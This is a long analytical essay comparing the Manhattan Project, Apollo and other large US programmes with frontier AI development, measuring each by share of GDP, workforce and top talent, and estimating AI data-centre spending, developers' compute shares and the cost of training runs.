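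The total also depends on how much of the cost of general-purpose forces is counted as nuclear. Many fighters, ships and artillery units could use either nuclear or conventional weapons, and Schwartz assigned 15% of the cost of such forces to nuclear weapons. That share comes to $1.2 trillion, more than a fifth of the total, and raising it to 20% would add $400 billion. He called the percentage the biggest unknown in the study and thought the true figure was much higher in the 1950s.

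A fair comparison with the Manhattan Project would count only the work taken over by its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the bomb plants and laboratories from 1947. The agency's operating costs were $293 million in 1950 and $565 million in 1952. It was also building new plants, and Time magazine reported on its tenth anniversary that its investment in plant and equipment had grown from $1.2 billion to almost $7 billion. Even if all of that growth had happened in the three years from 1951 to 1953, the agency would have spent about $2.5 billion in 1952, or 0.7% of GDP, which is less than a sixth of the 4.5% figure.

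Time reported that by its tenth anniversary the agency was spending $2 billion a year, as much as the first bombs had cost. Prices had risen by about half since the war, so in real terms its annual spending was closer to two thirds of the bombs' cost. It was a little over 0.4% of GDP, almost exactly the Manhattan Project's share in 1944. The United States kept spending at roughly the Manhattan Project's peak level for several years in the 1950s, in peacetime and with much less public attention.

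Much of this was production for its own sake. In 1953 alone, Schwartz found, the government committed almost as much money to making bomb materials as it had spent on the entire Manhattan Project. By 1964 it had so much enriched uranium that it stopped making more. One cause was that the Commission paid for warheads, so the Army, Navy and Air Force had little reason to ask for fewer. Spending was less intense over the Cold War as a whole. Brookings' *Expenditures for U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research, Development, Testing, and Production, 1948-1998* puts warhead research, testing and production at an average of $3.6 billion a year. Bomb materials cost a similar amount on average, bringing the total to about $7 billion a year in 1996 dollars, or roughly 0.2% of GDP.

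### Potter's database

A comparison can avoid relying on a few famous cases by collecting many more. Brian Potter set out to do this in *The US Megaprojects Database*, published in Construction Physics, his newsletter on building and technology. Volunteers contribute to the shared spreadsheet, which lists aircraft, bridges, skyscrapers, stadiums, telescopes and rockets, with dates and costs for most. Participants in a forecasting workshop on AI projects have since used the data.

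The spreadsheet is a good source of candidates, but it is not yet a reference class. It mixes government programmes with private ones, such as the Boeing 747, and finished projects with space telescopes that are still only proposals. Some costs cover development alone, while others cover a whole fleet. One of the telescopes appears twice, at $9 billion and $7.3 billion, and the F/A-18 fighter has two estimates that differ by more than a factor of two. For most of the aircraft and spacecraft, the columns for inflation-adjusted cost and share of GDP contain either an error message or a note that data are missing.

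The spreadsheet also records total rather than yearly costs, and pairs them with GDP in the year of completion. Dividing a programme's total cost by a single year's GDP repeats the mistake behind the 1% figure for the Manhattan Project. It would put Apollo at 1.8% of GDP, about four times its peak yearly share.

Which projects pass a size threshold depends greatly on whether it applies to total cost or annual spending. Take a threshold of 0.1% of GDP, or about $30 billion in the United States today. Measured by total cost as a share of one year's GDP, the Space Shuttle passes at 0.3% and the B-2 bomber at more than 0.4%. The Brooklyn Bridge also passes, since it cost $15.5 million when American output was around $12 billion a year. Measured by spending in a typical year of the project, the Shuttle falls to about 0.04%, the B-2 to slightly less, and the bridge to close to zero. Apart from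 nuclear weapons production, the American programmes that clearly pass the annual test are the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the B-29 and SAGE. Energy research is roughly at the threshold, and Atlas was probably above it in its best-funded years.

A yearly threshold of 0.1% therefore leaves only a short list of programmes, most of them military. Without a threshold, the category becomes enormous. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What you should know about megaprojects and why*, estimated that the world spends $6 to $9 trillion a year on very large projects of every kind, or about 8% of global GDP.

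### Failures and the largest case

Any list of past programmes is also prone to selection bias, because the programmes people remember differ from those they forget. Politicians who want a new programme tend to cite successes such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo rather than failures such as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation.

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to help companies make oil and gas substitutes, mainly from coal and shale, in plants that were too risky for private investors. Its founders had in mind as much as $88 billion of support over about twelve years. That would have been around 0.15% of GDP a year, enough to put it above energy research in the table. It closed in 1986 after spending only a small part of the money, because oil prices had fallen. The Congressional Research Service also cites environmental problems, poor management and the Reagan administration's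 lack of support.

Because it failed early, its actual cost was small, and a threshold based on actual cost would leave it out. The same threshold could exclude the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas. Moore and Webre expected it to cost $8 to $12 billion, but Congress stopped it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Abandoned programmes tend to stay small because governments keep funding the ones that seem to be working, so a list of the most expensive programmes contains too many successes. A better list would record each government's planned and actual spending.

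Some failures were still expensive. The United States spent fifteen years trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, an effort Schwartz called enormously costly and futile. He estimated that missile defence had cost $100 billion by the mid-1990s, and judged that the country was still not much closer to a workable system. Potter's spreadsheet does include a few failures, such as the Comanche helicopter, which the Army cancelled after spending $8 billion.

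Selection also happens before a programme starts. Flyvbjerg describes a "survival of the unfittest", in which the worst large projects win approval over the best because their promoters underestimate costs and exaggerate benefits. Those projects then run late and over budget. The Manhattan Project's low first estimate fits this pattern, although few people would call it one of the worst projects. A comparison that relies on famous successes and approved budgets will overestimate a new programme's chance of working and underestimate its cost.

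Choosing the largest programmes causes a different error, which is to overstate typical spending. The middle value in the table above is a little under 0.1% of GDP, less than a quarter of the Manhattan Project's share. Even that is too high for a typical programme, because the table includes only programmes prominent enough for someone to have added up their costs. Berg and Ho based their assumed budget on peak spending in the two famous programmes, so it reflects what a government could spend on a large project rather than what governments usually spend.

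## What share of workers and leading scientists did these efforts employ?

At its largest, in June 1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 0.2% of American workers and more than a third of the Nobel-winning physicists living in the United States. Writers use both kinds of figure to show how large the project's staff was, although the laureates' share is more than a hundred times the workers' share.

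A programme's share of workers and scientists can be measured in four ways, which are easy to confuse. Its share of the labour force measures how much labour of every kind it takes from the rest of the economy. Its share of all scientists and engineers measures how much it takes from technical work in general, and its share of one discipline how much it takes from a field such as physics or machine learning. The narrowest measure is its share of top talent, meaning the people in a discipline who pass a stated test of accomplishment, such as winning a major prize or presenting at a selective conference. Research programmes hire specialists, so the percentage usually rises as the group gets narrower. Each measure can count either the people employed at the programme's peak or everyone who ever joined.

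### The Manhattan Project's workforce

Wellerstein's figure for the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, 125,310, covers contractors' employees. Gosling puts the peak at about 130,000, and the difference is probably the soldiers and civil servants who worked beside them. Gosling also compares the project's labour force with that of the American car industry. That comparison fits only the total number of people who ever worked on the project, because carmakers employed more than 400,000 people before the war, over three times the project's peak.

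The turnover that Wellerstein described was highest among construction crews, averaging 20% a month at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge. At 20%, an employer has to hire 24,000 replacements a year to keep 10,000 jobs filled. Three times as many workers at Hanford resigned as were dismissed, and those who resigned did so most often because of illness. Turnover among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants was lower, at 6.6% a month.

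Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of the Manhattan Project's 610,000 hires came before the end of the war. That is 0.9% of the labour force, or 0.4% of all Americans. These totals count hires, so a carpenter who left Oak Ridge and later signed on at Hanford counts twice. For the same reason, the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project*, which gives more than 500,000 people over five years, may slightly overstate the number of individuals. The totals also leave out suppliers' staff. A history of the project published by the Veterans Breakfast Club suggests that people involved indirectly probably outnumbered the direct staff at the peak.

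Most of the direct staff were construction workers. The Army's official history, by Vincent Jones, lists about 129,000 people in June 1944, including 84,500 construction workers (about 65%) and 40,500 plant operators (about 31%). The operator figure seems to include laboratory staff, since construction workers and operators together account for nearly all the contractors' employees. Statista likewise puts only a small share of that month's workforce in research and development. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most, under 2% of the total.

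Wellerstein also cites estimates that the Soviet Union used about 600,000 people in all to make its first bomb, out of a population of around 170 million. That is just under 0.4%, about the same as the American share. The Soviet project may, however, have taken twice the American share of GDP. Neither Soviet figure is firm, but the count of workers, unlike the GDP share, doesn't depend on prices that planners set.

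### Physicists and Nobel laureates

Eleven winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics lived in the United States at the end of 1944. Four of them (36%) worked mainly on the bomb: Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, James Franck and Ernest Lawrence. Counting part-time advisers such as Isidor Rabi would raise the share to about half. These figures exclude Niels Bohr and James Chadwick, who also helped but had come from Europe to do so.

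With so few people, adding or removing one laureate changes the result by nine percentage points. A test based on prizes also misses younger scientists who had not yet won, such as Hans Bethe and Richard Feynman, who both worked at Los Alamos and won in the 1960s. Including later winners makes the project's list much longer, but a fair percentage would also have to count those who spent the war elsewhere.

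The project's share of all American physicists is less certain, and a rough calculation gives only the order of magnitude. The American Physical Society had about 4,000 members when the United States entered the war. Suppose that 200 to 500 of the people at Los Alamos were physicists, and that the project's laboratories in Chicago, Berkeley, New York and Oak Ridge had as many again. Then

400 to 1,000 ÷ 4,000 = 10% to 25% of physicists.

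Even at the upper end of the range, most physicists worked outside the project, many of them on radar. By a common estimate, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology employed about a fifth of the country's physicists at its height, so the bomb project may not have been the largest wartime employer of physicists.

### Apollo and the dispute over scientists

The usual figure for Apollo's workforce in 1965 is about 411,000 people, of whom 376,700 were contractor employees and roughly 34,000 were NASA staff. That was about 0.55% of the American labour force of about 74.5 million. Dreier gives a similar figure for NASA staff, rising from about 10,000 civil servants in 1960 to nearly 35,000 by 1964.

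However, that is almost certainly the workforce for all of NASA's programmes. The agency history that gives 376,700 contractor employees for 1965 also gives 36,500 for 1960, when NASA was spending almost nothing on Apollo. The 1960 figure must have covered other work, and the 1965 figure presumably does too. Apollo took 50% to 70% of NASA's money in the mid-1960s, depending on how much overhead one includes. If its share of the workforce was similar, it employed 205,000 to 290,000 people, or 0.3% to 0.4% of the labour force, which is still a larger share than the Manhattan Project employed at its peak.

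Scientists at the time cared more about who the workers were than how many there were. In 1963 Philip Abelson, editor of the journal *Science*, told a Senate committee that the movement of talent into space work was damaging almost every other area of science, technology and medicine. He also reported that, in his poll of scientists outside the space programme, 110 opposed the Moon project as planned and three favoured it. James Webb, NASA's administrator, responded partly by having the agency fund a new university programme that aimed to train about a thousand new PhDs a year.

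Abelson's poll recorded the opinions of people he chose to ask, so it cannot show how many researchers had moved. The United States had about 1.4 million scientists and engineers in the mid-1960s. If between a tenth and a quarter of the 411,000 people on NASA's work belonged to that group, space employed 3% to 7% of the national total, roughly five to thirteen times its share of the labour force. A drain of that size would have been noticeable in some university departments, though defence work employed many more scientists and engineers. Most of NASA's specialists were engineers rather than scientists, and when the agency cut its contracts at the end of the decade, the aerospace industry had more engineers than it could use. The complaint therefore probably applied more to engineering in the early 1960s than to science as a whole.

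### The frontier developers

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. The figures come from the company's filing to sell shares to the public, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The company grew more than fivefold in 21 months, faster than NASA's staff grew in the early 1960s, and it now has more than a third as many employees as NASA has civil servants. The count includes all employees, not only researchers.

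Even so, 5,300 people are only 0.003% of the American labour force of about 170 million. They would be less than 0.1% of the country's scientists and engineers even if they all had technical jobs. The share remains small when the other frontier developers are included. If five companies each employed 5,000 to 10,000 people on AI, their combined 25,000 to 50,000 would be 0.015% to 0.03% of the labour force, at most about a seventh of the Manhattan Project's share.

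That comparison understates AI's workforce, because the Manhattan Project's count includes the people who built and ran its plants. The equivalent workers in AI build data centres, run power stations and make chips, many of them in Taiwan, and hardly any are on a frontier developer's payroll. Anthropic's staff are more like the people in the project's laboratories, and the company alone employs more than twice as many people as wartime Los Alamos did.

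Anthropic's high personnel costs suggest that the people it wants are scarce. According to EconoTimes, these costs were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of more than $1.1 million per employee. Much of that was in shares, whose value had risen steeply, so the figure partly reflects investors' enthusiasm for the company.

The best-known definition of "leading" AI researchers is poorly suited to measuring what share of them work for frontier developers. The Global AI Talent Tracker, by the think tank MacroPolo, used papers accepted by NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It treated researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top 20% and those with papers chosen for oral presentation as the top 2%. By that definition, 57% of the top 2% worked in the United States in 2022, but this figure is by country and combines universities with companies. A similar count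 by employer would tend to underestimate the frontier developers' share, because they keep much of their most valuable work secret and their researchers therefore have fewer papers to submit.

Prizes are no better for identifying the leading scientists in such a young field. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. At the time Hinton worked for Google and LeCun for what is now Meta. Both have since left, so the companies' share of the three winners has fallen from two thirds to zero, even though their research staff grew enormously over the same period. A better test would be to identify the people AI developers compete hardest to hire, but the companies have little reason to publish that list.

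Rival companies divide the top AI talent between them. The Manhattan Project could move a physicist from Chicago to Los Alamos when the work required it, whereas an OpenAI researcher contributes nothing directly to Anthropic's models. The combined share of top talent therefore overstates what any single AI project can draw on.

### AI systems as research labour

Headcount was a reasonable guide to the amount of research labour in 1944 and 1965. It is a worse one now, because AI systems write most of the leading developers' code and do part of their research. In the simplest case, people hand over some of the work and spend all their time on what remains:

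equivalent staff = people ÷ (1 − share of the work done by AI)

A team of 1,000 people whose AI systems do half the work can do as much as 2,000 people would without AI. If the systems do 90% of the work, the team can do as much as 10,000 people would. These are upper limits, because people may not be able to divide the remaining work neatly, and everyone may have to wait for computers. Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on computing as on staff in the first half of 2026, so the number of experiments it can run depends heavily on chips.

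Anthropic expects the share to keep rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

How well AI systems do research is harder to measure than how much code they write. A model can write code quickly and still waste scarce computing on pointless experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to separate the two skills by giving each model a fixed research problem and letting it design experiments and draw conclusions, but not write the experiment code. A second AI system, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code and reported back to the tested model, which then chose the next experiment. The eight problems included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use one Nvidia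 H100 chip for up to 40 hours, within a limit of five days.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two people attempted each problem, using the same coding system and under the same limits. They were paid to study the field beforehand but could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. The models were compared with the best human attempt on each problem, which is a more demanding standard than the average expert's performance.

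The main result is a ratio of chip time:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time to reach a score ÷ model's chip time to reach the same score

A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, the highest of 20 models. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably more efficient than the best experts, but its lead could be small. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

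The quality of the models' final answers rose more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. Recent models' speed at reaching a good result has therefore improved faster than the quality of their final results. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary. A developer with enough chips could run about 32 attempts by the model for the price of one by an expert.

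The problems were easier to manage than most research at a frontier developer. Each fitted on one chip and gave a clear score within minutes, whereas developers run large experiments on many chips and often have to invent a measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts might also have done worse on this harder version, which they never attempted.

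The strongest experts also guarded more carefully against chance improvements. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Another recent Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and most either tuned a known method or combined several. This is weak evidence that people are more original, because none of the experts' submissions contained an invention either. The problems may have rewarded competent adaptation.

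TasteVal does not test how well models choose which problem to work on, and other studies suggest that they are weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model could in principle disagree because its judgement was better. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

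These results do not convert into a number of researchers. A multiplier of 2.3 means a model gets the same result from less than half the chip time on problems people have already chosen, not that each copy replaces 2.3 people. A conversion would need records of the share of each developer's research that AI systems do and how long people would have taken to do the same work.

The table gives American shares, with blank cells where the evidence above doesn't support a figure. The shares for Anthropic and the five developers count only people and treat them all as if they worked in the United States.

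| Effort | People | Labour force | All scientists and engineers | One discipline | Top talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak in June 1944 | 125,310 | 0.2% | | Perhaps 10% to 25% of physicists | 36% of Nobel-winning physicists |
| Manhattan Project, all hires to August 1945 | About 485,000 | 0.9% | | | |
| Manhattan Project, all hires to end of 1946 | About 610,000 | 1% to 1.1% | | | |
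| All NASA programmes, 1965 | About 411,000 | 0.55% | Perhaps 3% to 7% | | |
| Apollo alone, 1965 | Perhaps 205,000 to 290,000 | 0.3% to 0.4% | | | |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | About 5,300 | 0.003% | Under 0.1% | | |
| Five frontier developers, 2026 | 25,000 to 50,000, assumed | 0.015% to 0.03% | | | |

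## How much does frontier AI development spend today?

Spending on AI data centres and their equipment was about 1.3% of American GDP in the third quarter of 2026, roughly three times the share spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo in its most expensive year. But the frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic together will spend roughly 0.2% to 0.25% of GDP on computing this year, about half the peak share of either older programme. A single large training run costs far less than the two companies' combined computing spending.

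### The AI build-out

Furman (2026) calculated the 1.3% figure in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* by starting with all American spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment, which was about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. That total includes office computers and telephone networks that companies would have bought without AI, so Furman extended the trend from 2015 to 2022 and counted only the spending above it. This excess was about $440 billion a year, or 1.3% of GDP, and he expected it to reach 1.6% by the end of 2026.

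Juniewicz used much the same method to estimate 0.8% for the first quarter of 2026. Furman's figure is higher mainly because spending grew for another two quarters, but he also counted all above-trend communications equipment. Epoch AI considered that official category too broad to show the effect of AI and made its own estimate of data centre networking. It scaled up the revenue of Arista, which has 19% of the world market for the main type of data centre switch, to the whole market and assigned 70% to the United States. The result is about $25 billion a year, less than 0.1% of GDP, so even a large error in it would hardly change the total.

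A more important assumption, which both estimates make, is that ordinary spending on computers would have followed its old trend. The true AI share is higher than either estimate if companies have cut back on office computers to pay for AI, and lower if ordinary spending has also sped up. Epoch AI found some support for the assumption, because the growth in computer spending since mid-2023 closely follows American imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers.

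Companies worldwide will spend nearly $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, give a similar figure that includes government spending. This is a little over 0.8% of world output at market exchange rates (about $120 trillion), or just under 0.5% at exchange rates that correct for local prices (more than $200 trillion). By either measure, the spending takes about three to six times the share of world output that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak.

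### Why published shares range from 0.8% to 3.63%

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives the highest widely circulated estimate. It projected that American investment in AI infrastructure would average 3.63% of GDP from 2025 to 2032. That is more than four times Juniewicz's figure, although both cover data centres in the United States. The table shows how the main estimates differ.

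| Estimate | Share of US GDP | Spending counted | Ordinary computing removed? | Measured or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz, AI only | 0.8% | US data centres, computers and networking | Yes | Measured, first quarter of 2026 |
| Furman, above trend | 1.3% | US data centres, computers and communications equipment | Yes | Measured, third quarter of 2026 |
| Juniewicz, all computing | About 1.5% | US computing infrastructure | No | Measured, first quarter of 2026 |
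| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | About 2% | Largest US technology companies' computing clusters | Partly | Forecast for 2026 |
| Furman, total | About 2.5% | US data centres, computers and communications equipment | No | Measured, third quarter of 2026 |
| Epoch AI | About 3% | AI chips and data centres worldwide | Yes | Forecast for 2026 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 3.63% | US data centres, computing equipment and power supply | Partly | Projected average, 2025 to 2032 |

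Removing ordinary computing roughly halves both shares, from 2.5% to 1.3% of GDP for Furman and from about 1.5% to 0.8% for Juniewicz. (Epoch AI's summary page, *AI data centers*, gives 1.4% instead of the original article's 1.5%.) Ordinary computing therefore makes up about 1.2% of GDP in Furman's total and about 0.7% in Juniewicz's, presumably because his includes telephone and office networks and hers doesn't. This half-point difference accounts for about half of the gap between their totals, and growth in AI spending between the two dates accounts for most of the rest.

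Epoch AI's 3% is worldwide spending divided by US GDP. It helps convey the size of $1 trillion, but it is not a share of American output. The 2% from Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy has the same problem to a lesser degree, because American technology companies also build abroad.

Most of the hardware that companies install in the United States is imported. Furman assumed that imports make up 75% of the additional spending, and that they account for about 90% of spending on computers and 10% of spending on construction. Imports add nothing to GDP, so in his simulation the build-out had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, although it cost 1.3% of GDP. The 1.3% figure is the right one to compare with the Manhattan Project, because it measures what companies paid.

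Private investment outside AI fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023 and 2024 to 16.1%, and factory construction fell by 22% over the past year. The AI build-out may have caused part of this decline. In Furman's simulation, the extra demand from AI raises interest rates, which discourages other investment.

### How Van Nieuwerburgh reached 3.63%

Van Nieuwerburgh's projection starts with a campus that draws 200 megawatts and costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for the power supply. That is $41 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. He then multiplied the cost per gigawatt by his estimate of how many gigawatts developers would build, and divided the total by GDP.

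The United States now has about 57 gigawatts of data centres, according to Schneider's (2026) Reuters report, *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. Van Nieuwerburgh expects another 183 gigawatts by the end of 2032 and about 118 gigawatts after that. His model also includes 227 gigawatts of announced capacity that is never completed, which is more than two fifths of all the capacity in the model, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

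Van Nieuwerburgh's average was lower in March, at about 2.8% of GDP. In that draft he multiplied 200 gigawatts by $41 billion per gigawatt and spread the result over eight years. *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, an interview about the September version translated for a Chinese financial news site, helps to explain the increase.

| Assumption | March 2026 draft | September 2026 draft |
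|---|---|---|
| New capacity | 200 gigawatts | 183 gigawatts by 2032, plus early spending on projects that finish later |
| Cost of a gigawatt | $41 billion throughout | $41 billion in 2025, rising 4% a year |
| Total, 2025 to 2032 | $8.2 trillion | $10.3 trillion |
| Growth of GDP before inflation adjustment | 5% a year | About 4% a year, implied by his results |
| Average share of GDP | About 2.8% | 3.63% |

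At the March price, 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion comes from rising costs and from money that developers spend before 2032 on sites they finish afterwards. Van Nieuwerburgh said in the interview that the new share would be about 3.5% if GDP grew 5% a year, so slower growth explains only a little of the change since March. He put the average at about 3% if AI raised real growth to 4% a year, so faster growth would not lower the share much either.

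Van Nieuwerburgh's costs rise even though computing gets cheaper every year because he prices electrical capacity rather than computation. A better chip does more computation with the same electricity, but a gigawatt of the newest chips can still cost more than a gigawatt of old ones. This approach is reasonable for a few years, though nobody can know what a gigawatt of equipment will cost in 2032.

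The projection also requires spending to rise well above its current level. If the build-out took 2.5% of GDP in both 2025 and 2026, the remaining six years would have to average about 4% to bring the whole period up to 3.63%. The 2.5% is a generous assumption, because it is Furman's figure for a single recent quarter and includes ordinary computing. Revenue would also have to grow by about 80% a year. Schneider reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the industry needs about $3.7 trillion of annual revenue by 2032 to earn the return investors expect, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in around $100 billion. The 3.63% is best read as the cost of a plausible plan, and the 1.3% as current spending on AI.

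### The technology companies' capital expenditure

Five companies pay for most of the American AI build-out. Van Nieuwerburgh found that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly four times the $97 billion they spent in 2020. He projected more than $800 billion for 2026. That projection equals about 2.4% of American GDP, or 0.7% of world output. If 70% to 75% of the money goes to the United States, as Williams estimated for an earlier year, American spending would be about 1.7% to 1.8% of GDP, still around four times the share that the Manhattan Project or Apollo reached at its peak.

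The $800 billion is close to Furman's $840 billion only by coincidence. Furman counted what all businesses spent on computing in the United States, while the $800 billion covers everything five companies build worldwide.

Other estimates are a little lower. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) puts spending by the five largest technology companies at $380 billion in 2025 and about twice that in 2026. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's estimate of $670 billion for 2026 covers only computing clusters, and they published it in June, three months before Van Nieuwerburgh's paper. Small differences also arise because the companies' financial years end in different months. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that analysts expect such spending to run at about 3% of GDP every year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4% in 2025. That forecast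 is still below the pace Van Nieuwerburgh's average requires.

These totals still include warehouses and ordinary servers, but they increasingly leave out AI investment, because the companies have begun renting data centres owned by other investors. Meta started Hyperion, a campus with about two gigawatts of capacity, and then sold 80% of it. The joint venture that now owns it has about $30 billion of assets and $27 billion of debt, none of which appears on Meta's balance sheet. Much of Hyperion's cost should therefore be missing from Meta's capital expenditure, although Meta will use the site.

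The companies need outside investors because they are running out of their own cash. Epoch AI calculated in June that the five companies' capital expenditure would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Their plans now depend more on lenders' and shareholders' confidence in AI, whereas previously they could have kept building through a bad year on the stock market.

That belief weakened in the autumn, when AI shares fell sharply, but it is too early to say whether or how far the companies will cut their plans. On 9 November Furman wrote that analysts' forecasts for the build-out kept rising, but that recent events might change that. The national accounts for the fourth quarter, due early in 2027, will be the first to show any effect on actual spending. The effect could take longer to appear, since the largest sites take up to two years to build and companies have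 little reason to abandon half-finished ones.

### How much of the compute do frontier developers use?

Frontier developers rarely publish what they spend, so the best evidence is how much hardware they use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory probably had less than half. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

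OpenAI's share is the easiest to check. The company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch AI used the power needs of Nvidia's chips to convert this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, but new chips sit idle until someone installs them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were working, and if it takes six months, about 12 million:

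1.7 million ÷ 16 million = 11%

1.7 million ÷ 12 million = 14%

Epoch AI relied more on guesswork for the other developers. It estimated that Anthropic had a million or more H100-equivalents, because an internal OpenAI memo put the company at 1.4 gigawatts and one Amazon campus in Indiana alone gave Anthropic about 500,000. Epoch AI put xAI at 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta own about a third, but Google rents much of its share to customers, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI assumed that roughly half of each company's compute went to its frontier laboratory, which adds about 15% of the world total.

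The five developers' total is then 35% to 45%. Microsoft and Amazon also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting that work could add five percentage points. The total is therefore likely, but not certain, to be less than half, because the highest assumptions together give about 50%. The weakest part of the estimate is how Google and Meta split their compute internally, which neither company publishes. The remaining compute probably serves smaller developers, freely downloadable models, recommendation systems and scientific uses such as biology.

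The frontier share has probably risen since. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold, and Epoch AI expected a similar difference in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so another year at those rates would give them 20% to 27%. If the difference lasted five years, they would have about 80%, and after that their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

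### What the developers pay

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, and Anthropic's filing also implies a total of about $9 billion for those six months. Anthropic would spend $21 billion in 2026 if it stayed at $6 billion a quarter, or $33 billion if its quarterly spending doubled again in the third quarter and then held steady. Together, the two companies would then spend $71 to $83 billion, or 0.21% to 0.25% of American GDP.

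Salaries would not change this much. Anthropic's personnel costs are running at about $6 billion a year, or 0.02% of GDP.

A developer's spending can't be calculated by multiplying its share of compute by the year's capital expenditure, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Rent spreads the cost of a chip over several years and adds a profit for its owner. When spending on new chips is growing quickly, the rent developers pay lags behind it.

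The five developers' total can be roughly estimated from what OpenAI and Anthropic pay to rent compute. At the end of 2025, the five together used about 2.3 times as much compute as OpenAI and Anthropic alone. If all five paid similar prices and the ratio still held, they would spend $165 to $190 billion on compute this year, or about 0.5% to 0.6% of American GDP. That is probably too high, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry, and because Google makes many of its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin on them. Some spending is also counted twice, since Anthropic now rents one of xAI's largest data centres for up to $15 billion a year. The five together are probably spending about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak, though part of their spending pays for answering customers' questions.

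### The cost of one training run

A training run is a small part of any of these totals. Its cost can be estimated from its size:

cost = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP one chip performs in an hour × price of one chip for an hour

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, which the largest runs of 2025 probably exceeded, would cost about $140 million in computing at 2025 prices. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second. If it runs at 40% of that rate during training, because chips are often idle until data arrives, it completes about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, and the run would need some 70 million chip-hours. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its stock of chips grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which works out at roughly $2 per chip-hour. Rental prices have risen by about 30% this year, which would bring the cost of the run to $180 million.

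A run ten times as large would cost $1.4 billion at the 2025 price, or 0.004% of American GDP, which is about a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. Even if OpenAI had used every chip it had at the end of 2025 on a single run for three months, the run would have cost about $7.4 billion, or 0.02% of GDP, which is a twentieth of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

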